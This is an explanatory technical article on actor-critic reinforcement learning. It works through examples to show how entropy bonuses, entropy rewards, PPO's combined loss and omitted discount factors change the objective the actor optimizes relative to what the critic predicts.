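# How entropy bonuses, PPO clipping and advantage normalization change what an actor is trained to do

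## What are the actor and the critic each trained to do?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train two functions. The actor, or policy, gives the probability of each action in each situation. The critic, or value head, predicts how much reward will follow. The two often share all but the last layers of one neural network.

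The critic is trained to estimate the reward to come. The actor is trained to increase that reward, but its loss, the quantity its training minimizes, usually has extra parts. An entropy bonus favors spreading probability over many actions. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one round of training. Normalization rescales the actor's learning signal. None of these enters the critic's regression, so the actor may be maximizing a different function from the one the critic predicts. This possibility has drawn attention because an actor and its critic appeared to favor different goals in an experiment with the video game CoinRun.

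### A two-step example

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, use an environment small enough to work out by hand. It has two states (situations the agent can be in), $s_1$ and $s_2$, plus an end state. In both $s_1$ and $s_2$, the agent can take action $a_1$ or $a_2$. Every episode (one run from start to end) begins in $s_1$, where $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ and $a_2$ ends the episode. In $s_2$, either action ends the episode. The only reward is 1, for taking $a_1$ in $s_2$.

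The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that picks $a_1$ twice has a return of 0.9 counted from $s_1$ and of 1 counted from $s_2$.

The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The probabilities of $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both start at 0.5. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks every action, so $V(s_2) = p_2 = 0.5$ and $V(s_1) = 0.9\,p_1 p_2 = 0.225$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy, so $Q(s_1,a_1) = 0.45$ and $Q(s_1,a_2) = 0$. The advantage is the difference $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which in $s_1$ is $+0.225$ for $a_1$ and $-0.225$ for $a_2$.

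*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the return, which is what one run yields, from the value, which is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. Raising $p_1$ and $p_2$ to 0.9 increases $V(s_1)$ from 0.225 to 0.729 without any change to the environment.

### The actor's update

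Let $\theta$ stand for the actor's parameters and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return from the start of an episode. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which $J$ rises fastest:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points toward parameters that make the chosen action more likely. The advantage sets the sign and size of the step, so actions that did better than average become more likely and the others less likely.

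The theorem also holds with $Q$ in place of $A$. Subtracting any baseline $b(s)$ that does not depend on the action does not change the expected gradient, because the action probabilities in a state sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. In the two-step example, the subtraction removes the noise from the update in $s_1$ without changing its mean. Let $p_1 = \sigma(\theta_1)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $p_1 = 0.5$, the log-probability gradient is $+0.5$ for $a_1$ and $-0.5$ for $a_2$. Weighting by $Q$ gives an update of 0.225 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1125. Weighting by the advantage gives 0.1125 every time.

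### The critic's regression

No one hands the agent the true $V$, so the critic $V_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, has to learn it. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, a survey from November 2026, gives the usual description of the critic: *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) has it learn by regression toward sampled returns. The loss is a squared error against a target $y_t$:

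$$L_V(\phi) = \big(V_\phi(s_t) - y_t\big)^2$$

The observed return could serve as $y_t$, but it arrives only at the end of an episode and varies a great deal from run to run. Most implementations bootstrap instead, which means that the critic's own prediction stands in for rewards not yet observed: $y_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$. The gap $\delta_t = y_t - V_\phi(s_t)$ then doubles as a one-sample estimate of the advantage. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends gaps from later steps,

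$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose that the critic predicts 0.2 for $s_1$ and 0.4 for $s_2$, and that the agent picks $a_1$ twice. The gaps are $0.9 \times 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.16$ and $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage estimate in $s_1$ is 0.16, which leans entirely on the critic's guess about $s_2$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.70, exactly the observed return of 0.9 minus the prediction of 0.2. A common setting, $\lambda = 0.95$, gives 0.673. Low values of $\lambda$ cut noise but let the critic's errors bias the actor, something a mere baseline never does.

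According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track), the PPO code that most later versions copy computes the critic's target by adding the critic's old prediction back to the advantage estimate. In the example, that target is $0.673 + 0.2 = 0.873$.

The critic is trained by regression to predict the current policy's return. If another term in the actor's loss makes the agent play worse, the targets fall, and an accurate critic's predictions fall with them. The rewards are often preprocessed. On Atari games the same code replaces each reward with its sign, and on simulated robots it divides rewards by a running standard deviation. The actor and critic both learn from these altered rewards, so they share the same reward even when it differs from the game score.

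### From A3C to PPO and GRPO

The algorithms discussed here form one lineage. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), from 2016, ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each sending updates at its own pace. Its synchronous version, A2C, averages the gradients from all the copies and takes a single step. Both discard each batch of experience after one use. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found that taking several steps on the same batch with the plain policy gradient "often leads to destructively large policy updates".

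Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, deals with this by capping the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the policy before and after each update. The cap requires costly second-order computation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, seeks the same reliability with ordinary gradient steps. It weights each advantage by the probability ratio

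$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data, and it clips this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Across 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30, and A2C in one; ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old data, took the other 18.

A language model's critic can be as large as the model itself and need correspondingly large amounts of compute. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so "there is no critic" (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). Because GRPO has no value head that could conflict with the policy, only the gap between the actor's objective and the reward remains to study.

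### PPO's combined loss

PPO trains everything with one expression. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[-L^{\text{CLIP}}_t + c_1\big(V_\phi(s_t) - y_t\big)^2 - c_2\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L^{\text{CLIP}}_t$ is the clipped product of the ratio and the advantage, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. The entropy $H = -\sum_a \pi \log \pi$ measures how spread out the action probabilities are. With two actions, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely and 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

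| Term | Actor's own layers | Critic's own layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped policy term | trains | no effect | trains |
| Squared value error | no effect | trains | trains |
| Entropy bonus | trains | no effect | trains |

The policy term does not train the critic, even though the advantage in it uses the critic's predictions. Implementations treat the advantage as a constant when they differentiate, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as an explicit stop-gradient. They also treat the target $y_t$ as a constant.

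Shared layers receive all three gradients, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set their relative weights there. Mixing the gradients can make the critic better or worse at fitting its targets, but it does not add entropy to the targets. An entropy bonus affects the critic's output only indirectly, by changing the features in the shared layers and by changing the data, since a more random policy earns different returns.

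The competition over shared layers seems to hurt performance. An ICLR Blog Track post reports that separate networks clearly outperform a shared one on simple control tasks and suggests competing objectives as the probable reason, though the comparison did not isolate that cause. For Atari, the standard code shares layers and sets $c_2 = 0.01$; for simulated robots, it uses separate networks and sets $c_2 = 0$, so much published PPO work on robot control has no entropy bonus. Schulman and colleagues call $c_1$ irrelevant when the networks are separate, which is nearly right. However, the standard code also shrinks the gradients of both networks together whenever their joint norm exceeds 0.5, so a large value error can still reduce the actor's step.

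### Effective objectives, and updates that have none

The effective objective is the function whose gradient the actor's expected update follows. For the policy gradient above, it is $J$, the expected return. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) includes such a function in its definition of policy gradient algorithms, which perform gradient ascent on some performance measure.

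The most common form of the update fails that definition. Implementations usually leave out the outer factor $\gamma^t$, which would make late steps in an episode count for less, and keep only the discounting inside the advantage. Nota and Thomas, in a proof they clarified in October 2026, show that the result need not be the gradient of anything. In the two-step example, with $p_2 = \sigma(\theta_2)$, the expected update has the components

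$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the partial derivatives of some smooth function, differentiating $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would give the same result as differentiating $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. The first gives $\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$ and the second gives $\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$. At even odds with $\gamma = 0.9$, these are 0.05625 and 0.0625, and they differ at every setting of the parameters as long as $\gamma < 1$.

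Here the defect is harmless. Both components are always positive, so the update still drives the agent toward picking $a_1$ twice, which is optimal. Another example from the same paper shows a separate problem, an update that has an effective objective but a bad one. One parameter sets the probability $p$ of $a_1$ in every state, and $\gamma = 0$. In the opening state, $a_1$ pays $+1$ and $a_2$ pays $-1$. In the next state, $a_1$ pays $-2$ but leads to a reward of $+100$, while $a_2$ pays $+2$ but leads to $-100$. Always choosing $a_1$ gives the best return, discounted or not. However, the expected update adds $2p(1-p)$ from the opening state to $-4p(1-p)$ from the next one. The sum is negative, so $p$ falls toward zero and the agent approaches the worst possible return. The update's effective objective is $-2p$, which falls as $p$ increases, while the discounted return, $2p - 1$, rises.

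Nota and Thomas reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO, TRPO and A2C/A3C. All eight omit the outer discount, and only one of the original papers acknowledges the omission. However, the theorem concerns the plain update, with exact action values and fresh data at every step. PPO's loss on one fixed batch is an ordinary function with an ordinary gradient, so its effective objective is well defined within a batch. Such an objective may not exist over a whole training run, in which each new policy collects new data. The critic's bootstrapped regression is not generally gradient descent on any function either. With linear function approximation and under standard conditions, it still converges to a well-understood solution, but that guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

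### Three things a term can do

An extra term in the actor's loss may change which policy is best. We can check by finding the policy where the expected update is zero, or the policy that repeated updates approach, and comparing it with the policy that maximizes return. The objective $-2p$ is an extreme case. An entropy bonus may cause a milder change, because it rewards randomness even where one action is clearly better.

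Other terms change only the path or speed of learning. Subtracting a baseline is the clearest example, since it changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not the best policy. Such terms can still lead to a different final policy if a run stops early or settles in a local optimum, but that does not mean the actor's loss favored a different goal.

The mildest effect is a change of scale. If the policy term is used alone, multiplying every advantage by the same positive constant makes the effective objective a multiple of $J$, which the same policy maximizes. Changing the learning rate would have the same effect. But if the objective also includes an entropy bonus with a fixed weight, doubling the advantages halves the bonus's relative weight and changes which policy maximizes the sum.

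The conclusion also doesn't hold in general when the multiplier varies from state to state, as the missing factor $\gamma^t$ does. Leaving it out did no harm when each state had its own parameter, but it reversed the result when all states shared one parameter. Neural networks normally share parameters across states.

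## What does an entropy bonus in the actor's loss change?

An entropy bonus changes which policy the actor learns, while the critic still learns to predict environment reward. The critic can therefore predict returns exactly for a policy that earns less than the best possible return. The size of that gap depends on the weight of the bonus, which is the coefficient $c_2$ in PPO's loss and is called the temperature $\tau$ below.

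### Where the policy settles

Consider a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter $\theta_a$ for each action in each state and sets $\pi(a)$ in proportion to $e^{\theta_a}$. In any one state, the actor's update climbs

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \tau H(\pi)$$

with the action values $Q$ held fixed. The slope of this expression in $\theta_a$ is

$$\pi(a)\big[Q(a) - \tau \log \pi(a) - (V + \tau H)\big].$$

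No probability is ever exactly zero, so the update stops only where $Q(a) - \tau\log\pi(a)$ is the same for every action. That gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^\pi(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

*Combining Policy Gradient and Q-Learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) derives this condition for the kind of update that A3C makes. Here $Q^\pi$ counts only environment reward. The final policy must satisfy the condition, but we can't compute the policy from it in one step because $Q^\pi$ also depends on the policy's choices in later states.

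We can solve the two-step example from the previous section by working backward, with $\tau = 0.2$. In $s_2$ the actions are worth 1 and 0, so $p_2 = \sigma(5) = 0.993$. That makes $a_1$ in $s_1$ worth $0.9 \times 0.993 = 0.894$, so $p_1 = \sigma(4.47) = 0.989$. A perfectly trained critic predicts the policy's expected return from $s_1$, which is 0.884, while the best possible return is 0.9.

The bonus flattens the actor's action probabilities but doesn't reverse their order. At the fixed point, an action with a higher $Q^\pi$ always has a higher probability, so a tabular actor and an accurate critic rank actions in the same order. The advantages can also be computed from the actor's probabilities, because the fixed-point condition rearranges to $A(s,a) = \tau\big(\log\pi(a \mid s) + H\big)$.

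With a neural network this holds only approximately. The parameters stop moving when no small change to them would reduce the mismatch between $\tau\log\pi$ and $Q^\pi$, and some mismatch usually remains. O'Donoghue and colleagues used the relation to add Q-learning to A3C. They computed action values from the actor's probabilities and trained those values further on stored experience. Q-learning regresses each action's value toward the reward plus the best predicted value of the next state. The combination scored highest in 34 Atari games, compared with 10 for Q-learning alone and 7 for A3C. The relation seems to hold closely enough in networks to be useful, although much of the gain may come from reusing old data.

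### What the bonus omits

The bonus raises entropy in the current state. It gives an action no credit for leading to states where entropy will be high later. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call this version of the update "naive" and contrast it with a "proper" one that puts entropy into the return. With $H_t$ for the policy's entropy in $s_t$, the two estimators are

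$$\text{naive:}\quad \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - V(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla H_t$$

$$\text{proper:}\quad \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big(\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k (r_{t+k} + \tau H_{t+k}) - V(s_t)\Big) + \tau\nabla H_t$$

In the proper version, entropy is part of the reward, so the critic $V$ has to predict a return that includes it. Schulman and colleagues compare departing from random behavior to exerting "mental effort". The naive estimator includes the effort of the present choice but leaves out the effort that choice will require later.

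For example, an agent chooses once between left and right, without discounting. Left ends the episode with a reward of 1.0. Right leads to a second state with four actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 0.9, so going left is best.

At $\tau = 0.2$, the naive policy compares 1.0 with 0.9 and picks left with probability $\sigma(0.1/0.2)$, about 62%. The proper policy also counts the entropy available in the second state. All four actions there are equally good, so the policy is uniform and its entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The state's value is therefore $0.9 + 0.2\ln 4$, about 1.18. This is more than 1.0, so the proper policy picks left only 29% of the time.

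Counting paths gives the same answer. In this example, the proper policy gives each complete path a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{reward}/\tau)$. Four paths go through the second state and one goes left. The naive policy treats going right as a single option, regardless of how many choices follow it.

| $\tau$ | Naive: picks left | Naive: return | Proper: picks left | Proper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
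| 0.2 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 29.2% | 0.929 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.973 | 40.5% | 0.940 |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 0.988 | 64.9% | 0.965 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.999 | 97.4% | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 1.000 | 99.98% | 1.000 |

The naive policy earns more environment reward than the proper policy at every temperature in this example. "Proper" refers to the objective of reward plus entropy, on which the proper policy scores higher, with 1.25 against 1.20 at $\tau = 0.2$. The example also shows that including entropy in the return can make the actor prefer the action with the lower reward value, which a bonus could not do.

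The naive version also has a weakness. Suppose one action in the second state gives a reward of 1.1 and the other three give 0.8. The best plan is now to go right and then take the good action. But at $\tau = 0.2$ the policy takes that action only 60% of the time, so the second state is worth 0.98 and the naive policy slightly prefers left. The critic's estimate is correct, but it is low only because the policy will act randomly in a state where the choice of action matters. Many evaluations have the agent always take its most probable action, in the hope of removing the effect of the bonus. This restores the best return for the naive policy in the first version of the example, but in this one it yields 1.0 instead of 1.1. The proper policy's most probable actions return 0.9 in the first version and 1.1 in the second.

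### Whether the naive update follows any function

The proper estimator includes entropy in the return. For episodes of limited length with no discounting, Schulman and colleagues show that its expectation is the exact gradient of an objective, expected reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy summed along the episode. The policy affects that sum through its entropy in each state and through how often the agent reaches each state. The naive update accounts only for the effect on entropy in each state.

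The test from the previous section, differentiating each component of the update with respect to the other's parameter, shows what this costs. Let $p = \sigma(\theta)$ be the probability of left in the original example, let $\phi$ be any parameter of the policy in the second state, and let $H_2$ be the entropy there. The naive update has the components

$$F_\theta = 0.1\,p(1-p) + \tau\frac{\partial H_1}{\partial\theta}, \qquad F_\phi = \tau(1-p)\frac{\partial H_2}{\partial\phi}.$$

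The factor $1-p$ appears in $F_\phi$ because the agent only collects data in the second state when it goes right. $F_\theta$ does not depend on $\phi$, so its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is zero. The derivative of $F_\phi$ with respect to $\theta$ is $-\tau p(1-p)\,\partial H_2/\partial\phi$. At $p = 1/2$ and $\tau = 0.2$ this equals $-0.05\,\partial H_2/\partial\phi$, which is zero only where $\partial H_2/\partial\phi = 0$. These two derivatives would be equal everywhere if the naive update were the gradient of a smooth function, so it is not one. The example has no discounting, so the missing outer factor $\gamma^t$ cannot be the cause.

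This need not prevent convergence. In a tabular problem where no state can recur, the policy converges first in the last states, because the policy in earlier states affects only how fast that happens. The action values in the states just before them are then fixed, so the policy converges there next, and so on back to the first state.

That reassurance doesn't hold with loops and shared parameters. In *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) write the problem in terms of how often the agent takes each action in each state, which makes reward plus entropy a concave function with no local maximum worse than the global one. They derive the true gradient, which has the usual policy-gradient form but includes later entropy in the advantage. They argue that A3C's approximations may break the problem's concave structure, and that the algorithm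 might then reach a bad local optimum, diverge, or never reach a fixed point. Their argument shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen in practice.

When $\gamma < 1$ and the outer discount factor is omitted, even the proper estimator only approximates the undiscounted gradient, although the best policy for discounted reward plus entropy is still a fixed point.

### The comparison on Atari

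Schulman and colleagues tested the two estimators in A2C on Atari games, with $\tau = 0.01$, 320 million frames of training and three random seeds. They kept the settings they had tuned for the naive version. The proper version's performance was "the same or possibly greater".

The borrowed settings probably favored the naive version, so the proper version may be somewhat better than the result suggests. Still, three seeds are too few to establish a small advantage. The low temperature would also have kept the two policies similar in many states. In the left/right example at $\tau = 0.01$, both versions go left more than 99.9% of the time.

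Over a long game, however, entropy in the return can add up. An Atari controller allows at most 18 actions, so a fully random policy receives up to $0.01 \times \ln 18$, or 0.029, per step. Over 100 steps, that adds up to almost three times the largest reward the standard code allows in one step. Because entropy over discrete actions is never negative, it also acts as a small reward for staying alive. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this reward matters. The researchers added entropy to the targets of a deep Q-network, which learns action values without an actor, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the network seemed to do slightly better than the standard version. It did worse than the standard version when they replaced the entropy bonus with a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniform policy, which differs from the bonus only by a constant per step. They concluded that the benefit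 may have come from the constant. The same could be true of any gain in A2C, since that comparison also used entropy and not the KL penalty.

### Why add a bonus at all

People usually add an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. An actor learns only from actions it tries, and a policy that becomes nearly deterministic too early stops trying alternatives. The bonus opposes this more strongly as the probabilities become more extreme, because the slope of $-\pi\log\pi$ grows without limit as $\pi$ approaches zero.

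That explanation is incomplete. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) used a 5-by-5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They removed the need for exploration by computing the exact gradient, which covers every state and action without sampling. About 25% of random starting points still ended at the smaller reward. When they added entropy and reduced it during training, none did. The policy that heads for the smaller reward sits in an almost flat region of the objective, and a valley of poor policies separates it from the better solution. Entropy tilted the flat region and, along the line they examined between the two solutions, removed the valley.

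Ahmed and colleagues included entropy in the reward, so their result is evidence for the proper form of the bonus and applies to a loss-only bonus only by analogy. They also trained simulated robots whose actions follow a Gaussian distribution, setting its standard deviation to different fixed values. More random policies learned faster on the Hopper and Walker robots, even when tested without the noise. They found a smoother optimization landscape in only some environments.

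There is also a theoretical case that entropy speeds up learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that with entropy in the objective, the softmax policy gradient converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. It converges to the biased policy. In a problem with one state and one step, there is no later entropy, so the naive and proper versions coincide, and that policy is again proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$.

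An entropy bonus can also keep the policy from collapsing during training. Lehmann trained A2C on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with several bonus weights. When the weight was too low, the policy collapsed after some time, and the KL divergence between successive policies rose sharply. Lehmann used a bonus weight of 0.1 for A2C in the main experiments because its policies collapsed without a bonus. PPO, TRPO and V-MPO, which all limit how much the policy changes in each update, had no bonus and did not collapse. Lehmann concludes that these limits stabilize training as the bonus does for A2C.

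The experiment did not isolate the mechanism, but Gaussian policies suggest one. If an update moves only the mean of the distribution, by $d$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is $d^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the divergence for the same move. Without a bonus to keep $\sigma$ from shrinking, steps that were once safe could start to damage the policy. The weight of 0.1 is not comparable with the 0.01 used on Atari, because Lehmann's A2C normalizes its advantages, which changes their scale.

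### Annealing the bonus to zero

If the bonus helps mainly during learning, it can shrink as training goes on. In theory, this closes the gap between the return the critic predicts and the best return available. At the fixed point, an action that is worse than the best one in its state by $x$ has probability at most $e^{-x/\tau}$, so it lowers the average return by at most $x e^{-x/\tau}$. This bound is largest at $x = \tau$, where it equals $\tau/e$. The reduction is small for very bad actions because the policy almost never takes them, and for nearly optimal actions because $x$ itself is small.

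O'Donoghue and colleagues sum over the actions to bound the one-step shortfall of the action values by $|\mathcal{A}|\,\tau/e$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the values approach those of an optimal policy. Shortfalls accumulate over time, so the bound on the total is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With 18 actions, $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total bound is 6.6 units of reward. This is a worst case and a poor guide to the shortfall in a typical game.

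The gap can close much faster than such bounds suggest. For entropy in the return, earlier theory also gave an error proportional to $\tau$. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that in problems with finitely many states and actions, the error falls exponentially as $\tau$ decreases. In the left/right example, halving $\tau$ from 0.02 to 0.01 likewise cuts the proper policy's shortfall from 0.0026 to 0.00002. The speed depends on how far apart the actions are in value, so as $\tau$ decreases, the policy becomes decisive last between actions of nearly equal value.

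These results assume that the policy has time to settle at each temperature, and they don't cover a network that has already settled on a poor policy. Some direct evidence comes from Atari games. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent whose actor had an entropy bonus and whose critic's targets contained only reward, so despite the title, the agent lacks the entropy reward that defines soft actor-critic. The paper compared a constant bonus weight of 0.01 with one that fell linearly from 0.01 to zero and stayed there for the last 40,000 updates. The test covered five randomly chosen games, with about two hours of play each and ten runs per version.

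On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the middle half of the runs averaged 0.750 when the entropy bonus was annealed and 0.583 when it was constant. Annealing appears to have improved what the agent learned, beyond making it act less randomly at the end. If the constant bonus had only left the final policy too random, always taking the most probable action at test time should have recovered the difference, but it lowered the score to 0.470. The researchers consider the comparison between the two test methods inconclusive, and five games are a small sample. The annealed version was well ahead in Kangaroo but roughly level in Alien and Seaquest.

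## What changes when the critic counts entropy as reward?

An entropy reward gives the actor and the critic the same objective, but the critic then predicts environment return plus the entropy rewards the policy will collect along the way, rather than environment return alone. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC), which researchers use mostly to control robots. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe its aim in *Soft Actor-Critic* as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". The approach is still in use in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026), which combines a soft critic with a newer type of policy network on simulated humanoid robots.

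Most experiments that compare an entropy reward with an entropy bonus find that the reward adds little. On some tasks it seriously hurts performance, usually because the agent learns to collect entropy instead of finishing the task.

### The soft Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. When each step pays an entropy reward of $\tau H$ on top of the environment reward, the equations become

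$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big]$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big[Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \tau\log\pi(a \mid s)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \tau H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

By convention, $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ includes the entropy of the choice in $s$, while $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ includes entropy only from the next step onward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) defines both this way. Schulman and colleagues explain that the entropy in $s$ is the same whichever action the agent takes, so including it in $Q_{\text{soft}}$ would not help compare actions.

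We can now find the policy that maximizes $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ for given values of $Q_{\text{soft}}$. Let $Z = \sum_a \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\tau)$ and let $\pi_B(a \mid s) = \exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\tau)/Z$. Taking logarithms gives $Q_{\text{soft}} = \tau\log\pi_B + \tau\log Z$, and substituting this into the second equation gives

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_B\big).$$

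The KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi_B$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi_B$, and its value is

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

This "log-sum-exp" is a smooth version of the maximum. With a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, it lies between the largest action value and that value plus $\tau\ln|\mathcal{A}|$. It reaches the upper limit when all actions have the same value. The policy has the same exponential form as the one an entropy bonus produces, but the action values in the exponent now include entropy from later steps.

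In the two-step example at $\tau = 0.2$, the actions in $s_2$ are worth 1 and 0, so $V_{\text{soft}}(s_2) = 0.2\ln(e^5 + 1) = 1.0013$. Taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ is then worth $0.9 \times 1.0013 = 0.9012$, and $V_{\text{soft}}(s_1) = 0.2\ln(e^{4.506} + 1) = 0.9034$. This value is correct for the soft objective, but it is higher than 0.9, the most any policy can get from the environment. The soft-optimal policy itself has an expected environment return of 0.8842. An entropy bonus gives almost the same action probabilities here, but its critic would predict 0.884.

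Papers define the soft advantage differently. If it is defined as $Q_{\text{soft}} - V_{\text{soft}}$, then at the optimum it equals $\tau\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which is never positive for discrete actions. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) also subtracts $\tau\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which makes the advantage average to zero under the policy and equal zero for every action at the optimum.

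### Soft actor-critic

SAC stores past transitions in a replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ and trains on random samples from it, so it can reuse data that earlier policies collected. Its critic learns action values. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, give the standard version, whose critic minimizes

$$J_Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q_\phi(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r + \gamma\big(Q_{\bar\phi}(s',a') - \tau\log\pi_\theta(a' \mid s')\big).$$

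Here $a'$ is a fresh sample from the current policy, and $\bar\phi$ is a slowly moving average of the critic's parameters, which keeps the target stable. The term $-\tau\log\pi_\theta(a' \mid s')$ is a one-sample estimate of the entropy reward in the next state. SAC trains two such critics and uses the smaller of their predictions, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

The actor minimizes

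$$J_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\tau\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - Q_\phi(s,a)\big].$$

For each state, the actor's loss is $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the actor's policy to $\pi_B$, apart from a constant. It is also the negative of the soft state value computed from the critic's action values. *OffCon³* (Ball and Roberts, 2021) derives the loss from the soft state value, which makes it clear that the actor is trained to maximize the same function the critic is learning.

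The critic has more influence in SAC than in PPO, where it mainly supplies a baseline. SAC computes each action from the state and random noise, then passes the gradient through the critic into the actor. Anything that enters the critic's targets therefore becomes part of what the actor maximizes.

Entropy appears in both the actor's and the critic's losses. Removing it only from the critic's target turns the entropy reward into an entropy bonus. Removing it from both gives an older algorithm called SVG(0). Ball and Roberts found that the variance of SVG(0)'s policy quickly fell toward zero, making it nearly deterministic. This kind of policy therefore seems to need an entropy term in the actor's loss to stay random, but that alone is no reason to put entropy in the critic's target.

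Haarnoja and colleagues prove that, with finitely many actions, alternating exact soft evaluation with exact policy improvement converges to the policy with the highest soft value among those allowed. Neural networks only approximate both steps. The actor's loss also averages over states in the replay buffer, which may differ from those the current policy visits. A network that cannot fit the best policy in every state will fit it better in states that are common in the buffer, at the expense of others. In practice, then, the actor and critic share an objective only approximately.

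### What the soft critic predicts

Applying the soft Bellman equations repeatedly separates the two parts of the critic's prediction:

$$V^\pi_{\text{soft}}(s_t) = V^\pi(s_t) + \tau\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+k})\big)\Big]$$

The soft value is the expected environment return plus the policy's expected discounted entropy, multiplied by the temperature. For $Q_{\text{soft}}$, the entropy sum starts at $k = 1$. The entropy term varies from state to state, so if two states have the same expected return, the soft critic assigns a higher value to the one from which the policy will act more randomly.

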